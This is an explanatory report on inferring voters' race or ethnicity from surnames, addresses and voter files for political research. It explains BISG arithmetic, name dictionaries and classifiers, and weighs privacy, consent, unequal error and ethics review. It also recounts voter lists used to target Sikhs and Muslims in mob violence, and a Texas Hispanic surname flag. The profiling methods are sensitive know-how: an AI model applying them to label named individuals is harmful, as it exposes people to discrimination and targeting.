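# Inferring race or ethnicity from names and voter records for political research: ethical and legal risks

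## How ethnicity is predicted from names and voter records

Political researchers often want to know how people of different racial and ethnic groups register, turn out and vote, but voter lists usually do not record race. Researchers therefore predict it from each voter's surname and home address. They look up how people with that surname and people in that neighbourhood described themselves in the census, then calculate a probability for each group. Health researchers in the United States developed the method in the 2000s to look for unequal treatment where administrative records did not include race. Political scientists, campaigns, data vendors and expert witnesses in voting rights lawsuits now use versions of it.

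An inferred ethnicity is a race, ethnicity, caste or religious group that someone assigns to a person by prediction, without asking them. The surname serves as a proxy, a measurable attribute used in place of one that nobody recorded. It works well for some groups and badly for others, mostly because of the voter lists, the name tables and the formula that combines them.

### What a voter file contains

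A voter file is a list of registered voters with their names, addresses and usually their voting history. Outside the United States it is called an electoral roll or electoral register. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 required every US state to keep a single computerised list. According to *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024), a guide from the federal Election Assistance Commission, states collect at least a name, date of birth, mailing address and identifying number from each voter. Many also collect an email address, phone number, party affiliation, gender or race.

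A voter file may show which elections a person voted in, whether they voted by mail, and which party they registered with. It never shows whom they voted for, because the ballot is secret. States remove Social Security numbers before release, and most run confidentiality programmes that hide the details of people such as victims of domestic abuse.

State voter files vary widely in price and content. Ballotpedia's *Availability of state voter files*, a state-by-state table current to June 2025, lists the Arkansas file at $2.50, with names, addresses and precincts. Alabama's file costs up to $37,000 and includes phone number, birth year, voting history, sex and race. Most states forbid commercial use, but Ballotpedia notes that it is hard to police what happens to a file after the sale.

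Researchers mostly get voter files from vendors rather than state offices. One vendor, L2, supplies candidates, parties, pollsters and consultants as well as academics. It removes voters it considers inactive and assigns each remaining voter to a census block, a small area for which the Census Bureau publishes population counts. Other vendors add commercial data. Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (2018) describes files with home prices from credit bureaus, hunting licences, and guesses at hobbies based on magazine subscriptions. Pew adds that the files omit many unregistered people because they are built from registration records.

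### Why most files lack race

Most states do not ask for race or ethnicity when people register to vote. The national mail form, the Election Assistance Commission's *Register To Vote In Your State By Using This Postcard Form* (2020), has a box for race or ethnic group, but only eight states ask applicants to fill it in: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Tennessee. Applicants in other states leave it blank or need not fill it in. Of the eight, Louisiana and Tennessee make the box optional, North Carolina calls it required but promises not to reject a form without it, and South Carolina warns that it may reject one.

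According to the form, these eight states need information on race to administer the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Pew Research Center likewise wrote that the Act mandated the listing of race in 16 states or parts of states. That explanation looks incomplete at best. When reporters for WhoWhatWhy's *Asking Voters About Race* asked historians and voting rights lawyers why these states collect the information, several were unsure. Some guessed that the reason was Section 5 of the Act, which made certain states prove to the Justice Department that changes to their election rules would not harm minorities. But Section 5 did not cover Tennessee, and it covered only parts of Florida.

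Researchers call the race recorded on a voter registration form "self-reported race" and use it as the standard for checking predictions. The research data come from six of the eight states that ask for race on the form, leaving out Pennsylvania and Tennessee. In *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) counted an average of 34.3 million registered voters in the six states combined, of whom 62.8% were White, 21.8% Black, 7.9% Hispanic and 1.6% Asian. No race was on file for 4% of voters across the six states and 9.3% in Georgia.

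Self-reported race, the standard for judging these predictions, is itself imperfect. Hispanic people can be of any race, but L2 combines whatever voters ticked into a single field. In Georgia, according to Jerry González of the Georgia Association of Latino Elected Officials, officials may file a voter who ticks both a race and "Hispanic/Latino" under "Other". His organisation matched the state's list against 12,248 Latino surnames and estimated 244,190 registered Hispanic voters, about 50% more than the state's count of 162,670. The surname estimate isn't exact either, because it includes people who took the name by marriage. Still, when a prediction disagrees with self-reported race in Georgia, the prediction may sometimes be right.

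The other limitation is that nearly all testing on voter files takes place in the South, where Hispanic and Asian voters make up a smaller share of the electorate than they do nationally. A good score there is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well in California.

### Where the name tables come from

Data linking names to race come mainly from the census, in which people across the country report both. The Census Bureau has tabulated common surnames after every census since 1990. The bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) explains that the 1990 tables came from a follow-up survey and only later ones from the census itself. The table from the 2000 census, which covered 151,671 surnames and included the race of each surname's holders, made the modern method practical.

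The newest tables, from April 2026, cover every name that occurred 100 or more times in the 2020 census. They list 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). The first names matter most because the Bureau had published none since 1990. Each row gives a name, the number of people who have it, and their breakdown by race and Hispanic origin. The tables do not pair first names with last names. The Bureau also alters the counts to protect individuals' privacy, so the research version contains some negative numbers.

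Some surnames strongly predict ethnicity on their own. In 2020, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Hispanic surnames are also concentrated. The ten most common cover 14.2% of the Hispanic population, compared with 4.4% for the top ten among White people, according to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). But Black and White Americans share many surnames. The Center for Inclusive Democracy's *Race and Ethnicity Identification in Current Voting and Election Research Methods*, a memo by a committee of voting researchers, gives the example of Williams, whose holders are 45.7% White and 47.7% Black, so the surname alone does little to distinguish between the two groups.

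The surname table's cut-off at 100 leaves out about a tenth of the population, and the people left out are not a random sample. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) matched two million Florida and North Carolina voters against the new table in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*. About 31% of voters whose surnames were missing from the table were Hispanic, compared with 10% of those whose surnames were listed. A surname can be common in an immigrant community but too rare nationally to be included.

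To fill the gap, Rosenman and colleagues pooled seven voter files per state from the six Southern states and published dictionaries of 136,000 first names, 125,000 middle names and 338,000 surnames, each with the racial make-up of its holders. Adding the dictionaries to the standard method reduced the share of voters it put in the wrong group from 16.7% to 13.2%. For privacy, they dropped any name that appeared fewer than 25 times. An earlier version, *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2022), included about 1.4 million surnames, so the rule removed most of them. But as few as four people with the same surname can meet the threshold, because anyone registered throughout the period counts seven times, once per file.

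### Combining surname and neighbourhood

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of a neighbourhood to give each person a probability for each group. The researcher looks the surname up in the census table, then geocodes the address, which means locating it inside a census area such as a block or tract, and looks up who lives there. The formula is Bayes' rule with one simplification:

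P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(group | area) / P(group)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, the second is the group's share of the area's residents, and the third is its share of the country's population. The surname and area figures both already reflect the group's national size, so the formula divides by the national share to avoid counting it twice. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

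Suppose a country is 60% White, 12% Black, 19% Hispanic and 9% other, and people with a voter's surname are 30% White, 60% Black, 5% Hispanic and 5% other. Black people are then five times as common among people with that surname as in the country, and White people are half as common. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) multiplies each group's share of the voter's neighbourhood by that group's ratio.

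| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 60% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
| Surname | 30% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Surname ÷ country | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Area A | 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Area A × ratio | 40.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| **Prediction in area A** | **43%** | **53%** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Area B | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Area B × ratio | 45.0 | 25.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
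| **Prediction in area B** | **63%** | **35%** | **1%** | **2%** |

In area A the voter is probably Black, even though four in five neighbours are White. If the same person moves to area B, which is only somewhat whiter, the most likely answer becomes White. A researcher who keeps only the most likely answer (thresholding) would record a change of race when only the address had changed. The 53% is an estimate for everyone with that surname in area A, about 53 in 100 of whom should be Black, rather than a measurement of this voter.

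If a surname is not in the table, researchers usually substitute the national shares. These cancel out because the formula also divides by them, so the prediction equals the make-up of the neighbourhood. Everyone in area A with an unlisted surname gets an 80% probability of being White, whatever the name.

The formula simplifies by assuming that surname and area are independent within each group. Among Asian Americans, for example, it assumes that people with different surnames are equally likely to live in a given area. This is false in places. Dasanaike and Imai point out that Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and tend to live in different neighbourhoods. Filipinos, many of whom have Spanish surnames, are the clearest example of the problem. In a neighbourhood whose Asian residents are mostly Filipino, a voter named Garcia is more likely to be Asian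 than the formula implies, because the formula uses the share of all Asian Americans who are named Garcia. The assumption may also fail because surnames are correlated with wealth or because relatives settle near one another.

Imai and Khanna (2016) brought the Bayesian method from public health to voter files in *Improving Ecological Inference by Predicting Individual Ethnicity from Voter Registration Records*. They predicted the race of about nine million Florida voters and compared each prediction with the race on the voter's registration. Predictions from surname alone put 21.5% of voters in the wrong group and missed more than four in five Black voters. Adding the census block reduced the error to 15.2%, and adding party registration as well reduced it to 14.5%. Age and gender made little difference. Using party registration creates a problem for anyone who goes on to study how each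 group votes, because they have already used partisanship to decide who is in the group.

Ecological inference, the older approach, estimates how groups behave from area totals without labelling any individual. The totals rarely determine a single answer. If a precinct is 40% Black and 60% White and has 60% turnout, then Black turnout could be 30% and White turnout 80%, or both could be 60%, or Black turnout could be 90% and White turnout 40%. Researchers choose among such answers with statistical models that add assumptions. Imai and Khanna labelled individuals first and then counted who had voted, and their turnout estimates for Florida were closer to the truth than the standard ecological ones. They also released free software, which did a lot to spread the method.

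A common extension also uses first names, which adds one more ratio to the multiplication. Ioan Voicu proposed it in 2018 using 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. According to the memo from the Center for Inclusive Democracy, it improved predictions most for Black people. The 2026 census tables supply more than twelve times as many first names as Voicu used.

### Classifiers and language models

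Another approach is to train a classifier on the spelling of names instead of using a lookup table. Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018), in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, used the names and self-reported race of Florida's registered voters. They split each name into overlapping pairs of letters, so that Smith becomes Sm, mi, it, th, and trained a neural network to predict race from the sequence. Such a model can make predictions for surnames that were not in its training data. The choice of model can also change the findings. When they estimated the share of the money given to political campaigns in 2010 that came from Black donors, they got 10.2% with a model trained on census surnames and 7.9% with the Florida model, which used full names.

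Dasanaike and Imai keep BISG and use AI only for surnames missing from the census table. A text embedding model converts each name into a list of 1,024 numbers, and names of similar form or origin get similar lists. A small neural network trained on the census table then uses these numbers to predict the racial make-up of each unlisted surname.

Researchers can also predict ethnicity without training a model themselves, by giving a name and a list of groups to a large language model, an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text, and asking which group fits. This needs no labelled names, which makes it tempting for caste, religion or national origin, where there is often no official table to consult. The answer can't be retraced the way a BISG estimate can, by looking up the surname and block and redoing the arithmetic, and it may change with the next version of the model. If the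 model runs on a company's servers, the researcher also has to send the voters' names to that company.

### Who uses the predictions, and three risks

Academics use these predictions to study turnout, campaign donations and representation. Expert witnesses use them in voting rights cases, where a party often has to show that racial groups prefer different candidates. According to the Center for Inclusive Democracy's memo, Matt Barreto and colleagues argued in 2021 for using BISG in these cases. Parties and campaigns mostly get predictions from vendors, who copy race from state records where it exists and model it elsewhere. Imai and Khanna report that one vendor, Catalist, labels its guesses "Highly Likely", "Likely" and "Possibly", and they object that these labels are not formal probabilities. Outside politics, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted BISG to enforce fair lending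 rules.

Much of the published evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Imai is an author of the 2016 paper, the name dictionaries and the 2026 embedding study, and all three rely on files from L2. The work is careful and others can check much of it, but independent tests on other data would be more useful than another good result from the same source.

All of these uses carry three risks. The first is loss of privacy, because someone attaches a race, ethnicity or religion to a named person who never disclosed it, and others may then see it. This is a problem even when the name and address were already public, because the prediction is new information. It is also a problem when the prediction is wrong, and the person may have no chance to correct it.

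People can use predictions of race to harm voters or to help them. When Georgia was holding up 53,000 voter registrations, the civil rights historian Steven Lawson told WhoWhatWhy that race on the state's voter list "might be a way to target black voters." He also thought the data could help scholars and Black communities, and another historian, J. Morgan Kousser, thought it could be used in court to fight voter suppression. Both were discussing race that voters had reported themselves, but prediction makes the same uses possible in states that don't ask voters their race.

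The fairness risk is unequal error, when a method misclassifies members of some groups more often than others. The usual measure is recall, the share of a group's members whom the method assigns to that group. Sood and Laohaprapanon's surname-only model had a recall of 95% for White voters and 21% for Black voters. A turnout study that used it would base its findings about Black voters on an unrepresentative fifth of them and assign most of the rest to other groups.

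Reducing one of these risks can raise another. Adding first names roughly doubled that model's recall for Black voters, to 43%. This makes turnout studies fairer, but it would also give a better list to anyone who wanted to keep Black voters from the polls.

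## Deciding whether to infer individuals' ethnicity at all

Because no method removes all three risks, the first decision is whether to predict individuals' ethnicity at all. Researchers can easily skip this decision because the software is free and the census tables are public.

### The case for inference

Comparing how often Black and White Americans vote requires some measure of who is Black and who is White. The Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) analysed nearly a billion entries from voter files and found that White turnout in 2020 was more than 12 percentage points above that of voters of colour and almost 15 points above that of Black voters. The gap between White voters and voters of colour had grown since 2012, and it had grown faster in places that once needed federal approval to change their election rules, a requirement that the Supreme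 Court in effect ended in 2013. Most states' voter files don't record race, so a national figure built from them must rely partly on predictions. Without predictions, the national evidence would come from surveys, which have their own problems.

Inference can also reveal local patterns that census figures don't show. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) used BISG to compare the residents, registered voters and actual voters of Los Angeles. Three of the city's districts had a White majority among residents or registered voters, compared with five among voters in the 2022 general election and six among voters in that year's primary.

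Racially polarised voting, in which racial groups prefer different candidates, is harder to measure because voter records do not show how anyone voted, even if they list everyone's race correctly. Predicting race can improve estimates of the racial makeup of each precinct's turnout, but researchers still need ecological inference or a survey to estimate how each group voted.

Omitting a race variable can also harm people. The Urban Institute (2021), a research organisation in Washington, argues that missing race data has harmed communities of colour by hiding disparities in areas such as health, wealth and criminal justice. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports that poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records masked a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsies and Travellers. This example gives only limited support for predicting ethnicity,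 because a method that sorts people into five broad groups would also have missed the disparity, and Scotland needed better recording instead.

### What a predicted label records

Records of a person's race usually come either from that person, as on a census form, or from an observer, such as a police officer or a clerk. An observer's record depends partly on who the observer is. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) cites evidence that a mortgage lender is more likely to contradict an applicant's own description when the two belong to different racial groups.

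A BISG probability is neither of these. The voter has said nothing, and nobody has looked at them.

People's own answers also change. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that 6.1% of respondents in one analysis, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in the 2010 census than in 2000. Only 40% of those who reported several races in the 2000 census did so again in a follow-up survey. Self-reported race is what a person chose to say on a particular day, but that choice still gives it a legitimacy that no prediction has.

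Whether a name is the right thing to measure depends on the research question. A study of whether election officials reply less often to emails from people with Hispanic-sounding names should measure the name, because that is all the officials see. A study of Black and White turnout is about people who identify as Black or White, so the name is only a stand-in for how they identify.

Researchers who often use names as a proxy for race may start to treat race as inherent in names. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, point out that nothing in a name itself ties it to a race. Name tables record cultural habits of naming, which vary by place and period. Names like Williams are common among both Black and White Americans because of slavery, and a reader who sees only the census percentages can easily mistake the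 result of that history for a property of the name.

### Misrecognition as a harm

Misrecognition means treating people as members of a group they do not identify with. To find out how often name-based tools do this, Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had published in sociology, economics or communication journals and asked them to describe themselves. About 14% (19,924 people) answered. The researchers ran the respondents' published names through four tools that predict race and four that predict gender.

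A race tool's answer counted as correct if any label it produced matched any label the person had chosen. Even by this generous standard, accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%. The best tool misclassified 14% of scholars overall and fewer than 10% of White scholars, but about 55% to 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described their race as "Other".

Errors also varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, though the paper contradicts itself about the direction for Black scholars. Either way, the Black people such a tool identifies differ in background from the ones it misses, so a turnout study that used it would have an unrepresentative sample of Black voters.

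These error rates do not apply to voter files, because the scholars worked in many countries and the tools had no addresses, which BISG needs to separate Black from White voters. The argument about harm does apply, at least in part. Lockhart and colleagues base it mostly on gender, where they have more evidence. They cite research linking misgendering to worse health and to violence, and a study in which people judged misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person. On race they rely more on the history of scientists and officials sorting populations to control them, and on the point that other people's perceptions influence how people see themselves.

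How much of this applies to a turnout study depends largely on whether the label reaches the person it describes. A campaign that sends Spanish-language leaflets to everyone it has marked as Hispanic will directly misrecognise some Filipino voters. A researcher who weights a sum by someone's 53% probability of being Black, then deletes the probability, has not told that person they are Black. Lockhart and colleagues would still object, because they think automated sorting does damage even when people never learn of it. That harm is diffuse and hard to measure. It seems a weak reason to leave a turnout gap unmeasured, but it is a much better reason not to keep or publish labels for named people.

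They propose five principles:

1. Sometimes refuse to infer at all.
2. Match the method to the question, so that names serve for studying how others perceive people and not for studying how people identify.
3. Build the model for the population in question. One team did this for an Indonesian regency where the choice between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names signals how religious a family is.
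4. Study only groups that the tools identify accurately.
5. Report only totals, and check them for accuracy and bias in the population under study.

These principles conflict for a study of the Black–White turnout gap. Lockhart and colleagues consider names a poor way to tell Black from White Americans, so restricting research to accurately identified groups would rule the study out. They accept that some worthwhile questions will go unanswered. Reporting only totals would allow the study, provided the researcher checks the totals against people's own reports of their race. In a state without race data, that check requires a survey.

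### Voters who withdraw their answer

Consent is hardest to presume from people who had a chance to state their race and declined. In *Self-reported Ethnicity Changes over Time*, Ziyad, Lam and colleagues (2024) linked active voters' records in a public US voter database within each of seven twelve-month periods from 2015 to 2022. They compared the three periods that included a national election with the four that did not, and found substantial changes in recorded ethnicity in the run-up to elections. Most of the changes came from members of one ethnic group who stopped reporting their ethnicity.

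The results are preliminary, and the published abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the state or the group. Ziyad and colleagues interpret the blanks as a wish not to disclose sensitive information. They may be right, but race can also go unrecorded because of an administrative error. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank in North Carolina, found that in one week the state's count of voters with "Other" as their race fell by 181,034, while the White count rose by 148,995 and the Black count by 34,664. The elections board explained that the state's motor vehicle agency, which handles online registration, had not been passing on the race that people had given. The fault affected people who updated their registration as well as new voters. A similar fault elsewhere could make voters who updated their details before an election look as if they had withdrawn their race, though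 it would not easily explain why most of them came from one group.

More people in North Carolina now register to vote without giving their race or ethnicity. Cooper and Bitzer (2020), in *The rise of the Nones*, counted just over 2,000 who did so in 2000 and more than 96,000 in 2019. Millennials and Generation Z made up 57% of all such voters on the file, and Cooper and Bitzer suspect that younger people are avoiding labels. State law also makes it less clear whether the recorded answers are self-reported. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 7A*, a county board must make "a diligent effort" to complete whatever the applicant left out, which can include race.

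The consent problem depends on whether the state asked voters their race. People who register in a state that doesn't ask have not consented to a prediction, but they have made no decision for it to override. Predicting race for someone who removed it from their record does override a decision. In states that ask, only some blanks reflect a decision, and researchers can't tell which, so it is safer to leave them all unlabelled and report how many there are.

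A turnout gap that leaves out people who withhold their race describes only the voters who gave it, and those who withhold it tend to be younger. A researcher worried about this can estimate the racial make-up of the blank records as a single group, for example from a survey, and show how much the gap could change.

### A necessity test

A team can also build stopping points into the work. *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021), an Urban Institute case study, describes an attempt to add race and ethnicity to a 2% sample of American adults with credit records. The researchers checked for bias in the source data before they started, at each step of the calculation, and in the finished data, when they asked whether the result was accurate enough for its purpose. They recommend stopping if the remaining risk is too high, and setting up community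 advisory boards with power over the process.

According to the Urban Institute's slides on the project, the method consistently undercounted Black and Asian people, overcounted White and Hispanic people, and was less accurate in racially mixed areas. It used ZIP codes and ages but no names, so these results are only weak evidence about BISG. Two of the most useful questions the slides suggest asking before starting are whether the money would do more good spent on collecting better data, and what the next-best available data are.

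Those questions lead to a necessity test, under which inferring individuals' ethnicity is justified only if no less intrusive method can answer the research question accurately enough. A researcher who wants to know the gap between Black and White turnout in a state that does not record race has four options.

The least intrusive option is to use self-reported data from elsewhere. Georgia's voter file records race, so a month after the 2024 election the Brennan Center (2024) could report a preliminary finding that the state's Black–White turnout gap had grown by 3 points since 2020. But Georgia is one of the places that once needed federal approval for election changes, and the racial turnout gap has grown faster in those places than in the rest of the country, so its figure is a poor guide to Ohio's. Sometimes a researcher can instead link the state's own voters to another dataset in which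 they reported their race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez give examples from banking, credit and tax research, but note that cost, privacy concerns and limits on data use are often obstacles.

A survey lets people describe themselves and refuse to take part. The Census Bureau's Current Population Survey already asks about voting, but Demos (2025), a think tank, notes that its registration and turnout data are not available by county. People also overstate their voting. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes a large gap between the turnout people reported to a national election survey in 2016 and actual turnout. If Black and White respondents exaggerate by different amounts, the estimated turnout gap between them will be wrong.

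Drawing the sample from the voter file solves this, because the file shows who voted and researchers only have to ask respondents about race. But a precise estimate needs a large sample. Suppose 10% of registered voters are Black and 70% are White, with turnout of 65% and 80% respectively. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 Black voters, and the estimated 15-point turnout gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 11,000 responses, or about 76,000 invitations at the 14% response rate that Lockhart and colleagues got. Sampling more heavily in mostly Black neighbourhoods would reduce that number and requires only area-level census figures.

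Ecological inference does not label individuals, which makes it attractive for privacy. Imai and Khanna tested two standard versions on Florida's 2008 presidential election, where they could calculate true turnout from self-reported race. Goodman's regression fits a line relating a precinct's turnout to its racial make-up, and it assumes that a group votes at the same rate whatever its share of the precinct. King's method estimates each group's turnout in each precinct, within the limits set by the precinct's totals. Imai and Khanna compared both with a method that predicts each voter's race and uses the predictions as weights when averaging turnout. The table gives the average errors across 25 congressional districts, in percentage points. The last column is the White error minus the Black error.

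| Method | White turnout | Black turnout | Error in the White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | +0.8 | −14.7 | +15.5 |
| King's method | +4.7 | −21.5 | +26.2 |
| Prediction from surname | −0.7 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Prediction from surname, address and party | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

Either ecological method would have widened the estimated gap by more than the entire national Black–White gap in 2020. Newer versions exist, but *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) uses North Carolina's records to illustrate how hard it is to satisfy the central assumption. This is roughly that, once the researcher has adjusted for recorded differences between places, a group behaves the same whatever its share of the local population. In a state without race data, the researcher also has to take each precinct's racial make-up from the census, which includes children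 and non-citizens.

Individual prediction did far better in Florida, but the test may have made it look better than it is. Weighting by probabilities tends to shrink differences between groups, because each predicted group contains members of the others. In 2008, when Barack Obama first ran for president, Black turnout nationally came close to White turnout. If Florida followed that pattern, the gap was too small for this shrinkage to cause much error.

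Probability weighting can badly understate a large gap between groups. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested it on party registration in a sample of about 20,000 North Carolina voters. Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, and probability weighting understated that gap by 58% to 81%, depending on the tool. Imai and Khanna themselves warned that prediction errors were roughly unrelated to turnout in Florida but might not be elsewhere.

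*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) found that the performance of every method it tested varied substantially between states. The Center for Inclusive Democracy's committee considers BISG generally unreliable for estimating Black turnout in many places, and is especially worried about counties where every tract has a small Black population.

The result of the test depends on how the researcher frames the question. For one statewide figure in a coming election, a survey drawn from the voter file is better, and predicting individuals' ethnicity fails the test. Prediction has a stronger case when the question covers many counties, or elections too long ago to survey, and when the state has a large Black population living in fairly segregated areas. Even then, the researcher needs a small survey to check the predictions and should keep only the totals. Where Black voters are few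 and scattered, prediction is both intrusive and inaccurate, and if nobody will pay for a survey, the honest course is to leave the gap unestimated.

### What ethics review covers

University researchers in the United States usually submit studies of people to an institutional review board, a committee that applies a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The rule covers research that involves interacting with living people or handling identifiable private information about them, but it exempts secondary research on publicly available identifiable information. Where the voter file is a public record, a study that predicts the race of ten million voters may therefore need no consent and little or no review.

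Lockhart and colleagues needed a review board's approval for their survey because it asked scholars about their race, and they obtained written consent from every respondent. Oddly, guessing the same scholars' race from their published names would probably have required neither.

A review board could reasonably decide either way on whether the exemption covers predicted race. One argument against exempting it is that the Common Rule also applies to researchers who generate identifiable private information, and the prediction does not appear in the public file. But the regulation's examples of private information are behaviour that people expect nobody to observe and facts they disclose expecting them to stay private, such as medical records, and a prediction is neither.

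Even full review by an institutional review board would leave out many risks. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they are responsible for. A board would therefore weigh the risk of a leaked file but not the risk that a published estimate helps someone redraw a district. The rule also applies mainly to research that federal agencies fund or conduct, although many universities extend it to all their research. Campaigns, data vendors and most expert witnesses normally operate outside it. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, researchers also need a legal ground for handling ethnicity data, which ethics approval does not provide.

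The American Political Science Association expects more of researchers than the Common Rule does. Its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* (2020) says political scientists cannot leave ethical judgement to review boards. It asks them to consider the wellbeing of everyone their research affects, including people who never take part. It also says researchers should generally seek consent from people they directly engage, especially if those people might plausibly refuse.

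The guidance on consent does not strictly apply to voters whose names are in a file, because researchers do not engage them directly. Its reasoning does apply to voters who removed their race from the record, since they are the people most likely to refuse consent. The association also expects researchers to be open about their ethical decisions. They can do this by publishing the necessity test with the results, including the options they rejected and why.

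## Foreseeing who could misuse the results

Review boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of research, so if researchers don't ask who might misuse their predictions, probably nobody will. They should ask before running the software, because once a file of labelled voters exists, someone can steal it, a court can order its release, or a colleague can use it in a way nobody planned.

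The researcher needs to work out who would want a file of voters' inferred race or ethnicity, what those people could already do without it, and what the research would add. That addition is the study's marginal risk, and it depends on what the researcher releases. Releasing code adds much less risk than releasing a list of people with their ethnicity and home address. Name dictionaries and trained models fall somewhere in between.

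Past uses of similar lists make it easier to guess who might want the file. People have used them to find homes to burn, to try to remove voters from the roll, and to send clumsy campaign letters.

### Voter lists in communal violence

After two Sikh bodyguards assassinated India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, on 31 October 1984, mobs attacked Sikhs in Delhi and elsewhere, killing or injuring thousands. According to the 1984 Sikh Archive, a campaign website, the attackers identified Sikh houses from the voter records of gurdwaras (Sikh temples), then checked these against school registers, ration lists and the electoral roll to avoid missing anyone. A witness, Dara Singh, told the Nanavati Commission, an official inquiry, about people who carried a list of Sikh houses and marked them.

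This is testimony, not an official finding. The 1984 Sikh Archive says the commission's final report ignored the evidence about lists. According to Human Rights Watch (2014), courts had by then convicted only 30 people for the attacks, mostly low-ranking Congress Party supporters, and no police officers.

The evidence from Gujarat in 2002 is better. More than 850 people, most of them Muslims, died there in violence that followed a deadly train fire. Eyewitnesses interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Overview of the Attacks Against Muslims* said that the attackers carried voter lists and lists of Muslim businesses. The attackers also had computer printouts of Muslim families' addresses, obtained partly from Ahmedabad's city government. Investigators saw burnt Muslim restaurants and hotels next to untouched Hindu-owned ones. The evidence that the attackers used the voter lists to pick out Muslims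 is weaker, because it comes from press reports and an anonymous police officer.

Accounts also differ on how long the attackers had prepared. *Outlook*, an Indian news magazine, reported that efforts to locate Muslim businesses began months earlier. The head of the Gujarat branch of the VHP, a Hindu nationalist organisation, denied that his group had made lists in advance and said that the list of Muslim shops in Ahmedabad was made on the morning of the attacks. If he is right, a few hours were enough to compile it.

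Neither case involved statistical prediction. Everyone in a gurdwara's voter records is Sikh, so there was nothing to infer from those lists. But the Delhi attackers apparently combined four kinds of record to get a complete list of one group's homes, which is roughly what a labelled voter file contains. People had compiled the school registers and ration lists for ordinary purposes and had no reason to consider that mobs might use them.

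### The Hispanic surname flag in Texas

Texas uses Census Bureau data to flag voters with Hispanic surnames so it can determine where the law requires bilingual election notices. The state also sells this information, and The Texas Tribune's *Hey, Texplainer* (2017) found a "Hispanic surname flag" among the public data listed on the state's request form.

In 2017 President Trump's Advisory Commission on Election Integrity, which was looking for voter fraud, asked every state for detailed voter data. A researcher for the commission ticked the box for the surname flag on two signed and notarised Texas forms, according to a *Washington Post* story that the Press Herald reprinted. The commission paid about $3,500 for 49.6 million records, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. That number exceeds the population of Texas, presumably because the order included voting histories.

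The forms prove that the commission made the request, but not why. Kris Kobach, the commission's vice chairman, said that it had never asked any state to flag surnames by ethnicity. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Election-Fraud Panel Asked for Info on Hispanic Voters*, he told reporters that he couldn't think of a relevant analysis that would use the flag. American Oversight, a watchdog group, called the request "deeply suspicious", given that Trump had blamed undocumented immigrants for millions of illegal votes.

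Texas never delivered the data. Voting rights groups had sued, and a restraining order was still in force when Trump dissolved the commission in January 2018, according to a court filing that the Brennan Center posted. The court had blocked the transfer before the *Post* reported that the data order included the flag, so it was partly luck that the block also kept the flag from being shared.

The commission was one of many buyers that requested the flag. About one in eight requests for Texas voter data between January 2015 and July 2017 included it, according to figures in Talking Points Memo's *Bogus Voter Fraud Panel Asked Texas To Identify Hispanic Voters*. Many of those buyers probably wanted to send leaflets in Spanish, but the form doesn't distinguish them from buyers with worse intentions.

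### Campaign letters in London

Political campaigns are the most likely to want a list of people labelled by race or ethnicity. In March 2016 Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, sent letters to voters his campaign took to be British Indians. Fenton (2016), in *Zac Goldsmith accused of 'racial profiling' over letters to 'British Indian' voters*, quoted a recipient who called this a lazy attempt to treat all South Asians as one block. A week later, in *Zac Goldsmith accused of 'racial profiling' voters again in London Mayor campaign* (2016), Fenton reported on letters to Gujarati Hindus and Punjabi Sikhs in the name of the prime minister, David Cameron.

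The finer sorting didn't help much. One of Cameron's letters went to Barbara Patel, who has a common Gujarati surname. The New Statesman (2016) reported that she has Jewish roots and that her husband comes from a lapsed Muslim family.

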